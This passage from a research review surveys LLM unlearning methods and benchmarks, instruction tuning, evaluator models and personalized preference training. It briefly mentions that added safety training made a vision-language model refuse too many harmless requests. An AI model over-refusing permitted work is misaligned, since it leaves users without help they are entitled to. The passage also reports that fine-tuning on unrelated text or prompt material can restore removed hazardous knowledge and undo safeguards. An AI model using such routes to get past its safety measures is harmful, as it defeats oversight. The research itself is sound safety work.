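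Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can prevent it, but they found no clear pattern in when to stop. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimizes a different loss:

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of ascent multiplied by a weight:

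w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it is 0.24 when the text's log probability has dropped by 20, and 0.013 when it has dropped by 50. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so they still drift, but more slowly.

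Other researchers have kept the general approach but changed the loss or the parameters. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that replacing ascent with a different loss preserved most of a model's other abilities. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) reports that ascent can make the weights in some layers grow uncontrollably, and that passing the added parameters through a bounded function such as a sine prevents this.

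### Tests beyond exact text

Later benchmarks asked for much more than the 2022 paper had claimed. In *TOFU* (2024), a model learns 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Ideally, it should become indistinguishable from a model that never saw them. The test uses a reworded version of each correct answer:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the reworded right answer

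with each probability adjusted for length. A statistical test then compares these ratios with those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success, because it means that the test cannot tell the two models apart.

This test resembles the paraphrase probes in Chang and colleagues' pretraining study, and gradient ascent did badly on it. When 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, gradient ascent never reached the passing score of 0.05. With larger shares, a model could score well only by becoming unusable, and some models produced gibberish after two training passes. Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with ordinary training on the remaining authors. Their method was the only one to pass at 10% while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

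Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. They scored a model from 0 to 100 on how closely its output matched the original text or the correct answer. The results for news include variants that also train on the articles the model should keep:

| Model | Reciting removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on kept articles |
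|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, plus kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

Gradient ascent removed the articles by destroying the model, as did NPO when it was run without the kept articles. The model in the last row could hardly recite the articles, yet it answered questions about them almost as well as before. A developer who only measured recitation would think the removal had worked, so exact text and knowledge need separate tests. Neither TOFU nor MUSE tests composition, where a model has to combine several removed statements.

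Lee and colleagues also found that models got worse as removal requests accumulated, whereas Jang and colleagues had removed four groups of text in a row with almost no loss. Each group in the 2022 experiment had 6,400 tokens, compared with about 800,000 in MUSE.

MUSE also tests whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data. Most methods failed, either because they left the loss on the removed text too low or because they raised it suspiciously high. A rule without a floor cannot catch this leak. The measure is noisy, and *EvoMU* (2026) warns that it can vary widely from one sample of text to another.

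Averages can also hide the greater privacy risk to people whose data is rare. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, used emails from the energy company Enron, in which Houston's area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown's only once. They replaced the area codes in the emails to be removed with the rarest one, changing nothing else, and compared how much membership information leaked after unlearning. Across six methods and several datasets, leakage was at least 20% higher for rare data in most cases. For gradient ascent on the small GPT-2 model, the replacement raised one attack's leakage score from 0.151 to 0.242. On the larger Llama-2, ascent overshot so far that two of the three attacks could identify emails with common area codes more easily than those with the rare one. Jang and colleagues applied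 their forgetting rule to the average of 32 passages, so an unusual passage could have stayed above the threshold unnoticed.

### From private passages to hazardous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge of biology is harder to specify for removal than a phone number, because a developer can't list every sentence that expresses it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied unlearning to this kind of knowledge. The benchmark contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen to be close to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. O'Brien and colleagues later used the benchmark in their filtering experiments.

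Their method, which they first called CUT, is now better known as RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. In the version called CUT, the researchers run a prompt such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and the same prompt with "an expert" through the original model, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. This gives a direction h that stands for lacking the knowledge. They then train the model to minimize

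‖A_new(x_f) − (A_old(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α·‖A_new(x_r) − A_old(x_r)‖²

where A_old and A_new are the activations before and after the change, x_f is hazardous text, x_r is harmless text, and c and α set the strength of the two parts. The first part moves activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice, and the second keeps activations on harmless text where they were. Unlike gradient ascent, the training has a fixed target.

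RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. LLMU, which relies partly on gradient ascent, lowered biology accuracy only to 59.5% and general knowledge accuracy to 45.2%. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations, and these recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such imprecision to changing activations without regard to what they represent. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that developers cannot easily interpret what RMU has changed in the parameters.

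### Whether the knowledge comes back

The main objection to unlearning is that later training often restores what it removed. In the 2022 paper, Jang and colleagues found that groups of passages stayed forgotten while the model unlearned more text, but they did not test whether ordinary training would restore them. Li and colleagues saw a hint of the problem during unlearning. CUT worked better when the harmless text was unrelated to the hazardous subject, because related text could teach the model the same knowledge again.

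O'Brien and colleagues provide the clearest measurement, finding a more than tenfold gap between models pretrained on filtered data and models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on unrelated text undid the added safeguards, so such methods probably often suppress knowledge without erasing it. Knowledge may also return without training. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which material in the prompt brought it back.

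One reply is that an attacker can retrain a model only with access to its parameters or to a fine-tuning service. Li and colleagues propose unlearning mainly for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. They would also give approved researchers an unrestricted version. Neither measure protects a model that anyone can download.

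For private data, another possible reply is that someone who already has a phone number gains little by teaching it back to a model. That works only if restoring the number requires the number itself. If unrelated text is enough, as it was for the biology safeguards, an attacker could recover data they never had. Jang and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether unrelated text can restore exact passages.

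By 2026, researchers were testing the different aims separately. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses TOFU for deletion requests, MUSE for copyrighted text and WMDP for hazardous knowledge. Scores have continued to improve. *GROM* (2026) reports a privacy leakage of −3.80 on the MUSE news articles. A score of zero matches a model trained without the articles, and NPO scores above 100. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports better forgetting than competing methods on TOFU, but its results are for Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, two small models from 2023. Neither TOFU nor MUSE tests whether the removal survives further ordinary training, so a better score does not mean that it will last. *Cascade* (2026) targets recoverability, and its TOFU results include a measure of how easily someone can extract the removed text.

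## Training models to follow instructions, grading them and fitting them to preferences

Unlearning removes something from a pretrained model, but most training after pretraining aims to make the model do what people ask. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good completions. The loss is again a negative log probability, but it counts only the completion's tokens. Seo's group has studied this kind of training, how to grade the trained models' answers, and what to do when people want different answers. Most of the papers have Joel Jang or Seungone Kim, both then at KAIST, as first author.

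### One task or hundreds

In early 2023, researchers generally believed that a model should train on as many tasks as possible. A well-known example was T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 300 tasks together. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared it with "expert" models that each learned one task. They froze the parameters of a T5 model and trained a separate add-on of about 100 million parameters for each of 296 tasks. Each task was a dataset combined with one wording of the instruction, and the 296 tasks came from only 36 datasets.

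Only seven of the 296 experts beat T0-3B on average across 11 datasets that were new to both. The best had trained only on commonsense multiple-choice questions, and it averaged 54.63% against 51.43% for T0-3B. That comparison favours the expert, because Jang and colleagues picked it for its results on those same 11 datasets. On 13 further datasets from the BIG-bench collection, its lead shrank to 1.29 points, and T0-3B did better on seven of the 13. Training on one well-chosen task can evidently work about as well as training on hundreds.

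The difficulty is choosing the expert. An expert trained to summarize dialogues beat T0-3B by 6.83 points on eight writing tasks but trailed it by 9.15 points on the 11 classification datasets. Picking the best expert for each dataset in hindsight would have raised the average on those 11 datasets to 63.37%. Jang and colleagues also tried automatic selection, which compares 32 unlabeled examples of the new task with stored examples from each expert's training. This method averaged 53.48% on the classification datasets and did worse than T0-3B on the writing tasks.

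Separate experts solve one problem from the lab's 2021 work on updating facts, where new training disrupted old knowledge. When Jang and colleagues added eight experts for new tasks, accuracy on the original tasks stayed at 57.70% because the old experts had not changed. The largest model they tested that was trained on many tasks together had 11 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that tasks may interfere less with one another in bigger models.

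### Learning from written-out reasoning

The number of tasks mattered more when models were trained on written reasoning. Large models often do better on hard questions if they write out their steps first, a technique called chain of thought, but in 2023 smaller models gained little from it. Earlier chain-of-thought training data covered only nine datasets. In *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's Codex model to write 1.84 million explanations across 1,060 tasks. They gave Codex the correct answer with each question, so it only had to explain the answer.

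The team then trained two sizes of Flan-T5, a model that had already been through instruction tuning, on these explanations. They tested the results on 27 datasets from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 34.06 | 37.14 | 35.60 |
| The same after training on explanations | 38.40 | 36.18 | 37.29 |
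| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 38.57 | 40.99 | 39.78 |
| The same after training on explanations | 42.20 | 42.56 | 42.38 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 4.34 and 2.60 points, but these come from different columns. With reasoning, the smaller model gained 4.34 points and the larger gained 3.63. The smaller model also became slightly worse at answering directly.

Kim and colleagues found that 10,000 explanations spread over all 1,060 tasks worked better than 180,000 from the nine older datasets. This seems to conflict with the success of the single-task experts, but the two studies used different tests. Jang and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice training did well in their study because all 11 datasets were classification tasks that involved some form of question answering. BIG-Bench Hard is more varied and includes tasks with free-form answers. How much data instruction tuning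 needs was still an open question two years later, when *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) described one line of research that uses very large collections and another that puts quality before quantity.

The explanations also made the model easier to adapt. With 64 further examples from each of four legal and medical datasets, the larger model averaged 68.96%, against 66.59% for the best version of Flan-T5. ChatGPT scored 54.98% with examples in its prompt, but the texts were too long for all 64 to fit.

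### Splitting one score into skills

Unlike multiple-choice answers, which a program can check, essays and advice need a judge. By 2023 many researchers were asking GPT-4 to give such answers a single overall score, which shows that one answer is better than another but not why. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) divided the score into 12 skills, including logical correctness, factuality, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. For each of 1,740 instructions, GPT-4 selected the three most relevant skills. A grader then scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each, using a written description of what each score means.

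To check the grades, Ye and colleagues had ten people score answers to 200 of the instructions and measured the Pearson correlation between their scores x and the grader's scores y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A constant difference between the two sets doesn't change the result. For example, if people give three answers 2, 3 and 5 and a harsher grader gives them 1, 2 and 4, the correlation is still 1.

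Grading each skill separately raised GPT-4's correlation with the human graders from 0.673 to 0.732. Without a reference answer (an example of a good reply), the correlation fell to 0.566. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, the Pearson correlation did not improve.

Ye and colleagues also describe model graders' tendency to prefer long answers and answers written in their own style. On some skills, GPT-4 favoured GPT-3.5's answers over those of Google's Bard when people did not. To test the effect of length, the team had GPT-3.5 make its answers wordier without changing their content. GPT-4 was more likely to give the wordier answer the same score when it graded by skill, and most likely when it had a checklist written for that question. Human graders tended to give middle scores, and they tired when grading long technical answers.

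The separate scores showed that open models trained on GPT-3.5's answers had learned to imitate its style without acquiring its factual knowledge. They nearly matched it on readability and conciseness but fell far behind on logic and factual knowledge, a gap that an overall score could hide.

### An evaluator model that anyone can run

Results graded by GPT-4 were hard to reproduce because OpenAI could change the model at any time, and grading 16 models on 1,000 questions each could cost more than $2,000. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open model to do the same job. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, with 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers of different quality for each instruction. GPT-4 then wrote feedback on all 100,000 answers. The team trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, to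 reproduce the feedback and scores.

Prometheus takes four inputs. In one example from the paper, they were these:

- **Instruction:** explain photosynthesis to a middle school student.
- **Answer to grade:** an explanation that uses "chlorophyll", "chloroplasts" and the chemical formula of glucose.
- **Rubric:** whether a non-expert could understand the answer, with a description of each score. An answer full of jargon gets 1, one that is somewhat clear but still challenging gets 3, and one with no reliance on complex language gets 5.
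- **Reference answer:** an explanation worth 5, which compares plants to little chefs gathering ingredients.

The output is written feedback followed by a score. Prometheus's feedback listed the difficult terms, including "oxygen" and even "photosynthesis", the word the student had to learn. It recommended simpler language and more relatable comparisons, and ended with a score of 3. GPT-4 gave the same score, and human graders rated the two pieces of feedback as equally good.

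On 45 answers, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores correlated with human graders' scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. People also preferred its feedback to GPT-4's in about 59% of comparisons. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. The correlation would not reveal that harshness if it were the same for every answer.

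None of these 45 answers involved coding or mathematics. In a separate example, a program was supposed to count how often one word appeared in a file, but it replaced that word with each new word it read and so counted every word. GPT-4 found the error and gave the program 3, while Prometheus praised it as correct and gave it 5. Kim and colleagues also found that Prometheus depended heavily on the reference answer. When they trained a smaller version without reference answers, its correlation with GPT-4's scores on new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626.

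The original Prometheus did much worse in a larger test. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, compared evaluators' scores with the human scores from FLASK, which cover 2,000 answers. The original Prometheus reached a correlation of 0.449, compared with 0.555 for its successor, Prometheus 2, and 0.679 for GPT-4.

Prometheus 2 can also choose the better of two answers. The team trained one evaluator to give scores and another to make choices, then combined the parameters of the two. In the simplest version, this is a weighted average:

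θ = α · θ_score + (1 − α) · θ_choice

where α sets the share of the first evaluator. For the larger model, the combined evaluator agreed with people on 79.15% of choices, compared with 75.29% for a model that had trained on both jobs at once. Combining two evaluators that did the same job brought no such gain. Kim and colleagues could not fully explain the effect, and they recommend using evaluator models alongside human graders.

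### How far to trust the grades

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since far stronger models have replaced both the graders and the models they graded, but the methods have lasted better. *The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) extended them to 765 questions in nine areas, including planning, safety, tool use and inferring what other people think. Every question has its own rubric. For one question, the criterion is whether the answer predicts that Emma will persuade Max not to break a castle by reminding him of something he has experienced. FLASK had used such specific criteria only for its 89 hardest questions, because the criteria take more work to prepare.

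Five evaluator models graded 103 models on these questions. The grades showed open models catching up with commercial ones at following instructions, but not at reasoning or using tools. The evaluators' scores correlated significantly with human scores in all nine areas. This means the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be low.

These graders are also limited by their dependence on references and rubrics, because someone has to know what a good answer looks like before the model can apply that standard thousands of times. They can grade an explanation of photosynthesis, but they are much less useful for checking an answer that no available person knows how to judge.

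### When people want different answers

A rubric lets each user define a good answer, but ordinary training uses one definition for everyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) objected that RLHF serves an average user. Jang was by then at the University of Washington, and Seo is not an author.

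Suppose one user wants explanations a young child could follow, and another wants explanations only a PhD student could follow. A plain answer earns a reward of +1 from the first user and −1 from the second, while a technical answer earns the reverse. Each answer's rewards add up to 0, so training on the sum favours neither.

Jang and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each preference and averaged the parameters of the models a user asked for. If the first user also wants short and friendly answers, the result with equal weights is

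θ = ⅓ · θ_simple + ⅓ · θ_short + ⅓ · θ_friendly

A parameter with values 0.30, 0.36 and 0.54 in the three models becomes 0.40 in the averaged model. If the second user wants detailed and friendly answers, the system combines the expert, detailed and friendly models. Both users share the friendly model, and the system never has to average "simple" with "expert".

The experiment had three such pairs of opposites, so it used six models for eight possible combinations. In general, d pairs require 2d models and give 2^d combinations. Ten pairs would need 20 models, while a method that trained on every combination would have to cover 1,024. Adding a new preference requires only one more model.

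The team tested the method on 50 prompts with all eight combinations, using a 7-billion-parameter model. These are the percentages of comparisons that Personalized Soups won, leaving out ties:

| Opponent | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no preferences given | 59.86 | 60.61 |
| Single model after ordinary RLHF | 54.91 | 55.03 |
| Original model with the preferences in the prompt | 55.00 | 62.50 |
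| Single model trained on all eight combinations | 53.04 | 43.79 |

Personalized Soups beat prompting and, by a modest margin, ordinary RLHF. GPT-4 slightly preferred it to the model trained on every combination of preferences, but human judges preferred the latter. The scoring was lenient, because an answer could win by doing better on two preferences and worse on the third.

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024), a later paper from Seo's group, replaces the set of models with a single one. It puts the user's preferences in the system message, a part of the input that sets how a model behaves throughout a conversation. The model trains on a wide variety of these messages so that it can follow new ones, much as instruction tuning prepares a model for new tasks. Users can then add a preference by writing a sentence, without another round of training.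 The model in Jang and colleagues' test of prompting, by contrast, had no special training to follow the preferences.

One objection to both methods is that some preferences should not be served, since a user may want help with a weapon or answers that confirm a delusion. Jang and colleagues argue that users should control the style of the answers they receive and that uncommon preferences should be accommodated, and they cite earlier work that proposes a policy framework for personalized models. Their design also gives the developer some control, since a preference has no effect until someone trains a model for it. When preferences are written as free text in a system message, the developer loses this control and the model itself has to refuse. Averaging has a different weakness, because if one model in the mixture is responsible for safe behaviour, every added preference reduces that model's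 share.

### Safety after further training

Training with no harmful content can also weaken refusals. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) reports that teaching a language model to handle images made it less safe even when the training data was safe, possibly because the training altered layers that matter for safety. Additional safety training restored some of the lost safety but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Merging model weights, the same basic operation as in Prometheus 2 and Personalized Soups, worked best. The loss of safety fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that unrelated text can undo safeguards added after pretraining.

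*The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) also studies written-out reasoning and classifies the strategies that models use. It compares these strategies on six criteria, such as whether a model reasons from examples to a rule or from a rule to a case. On safety tests, Distill-R1 and QwQ, which each have 32 billion parameters, differed by as much as 1.44 standard deviations on a criterion. This large gap shows that models of the same size can approach a dangerous request in very different ways, but a difference in strategy alone does not show which model is safer.
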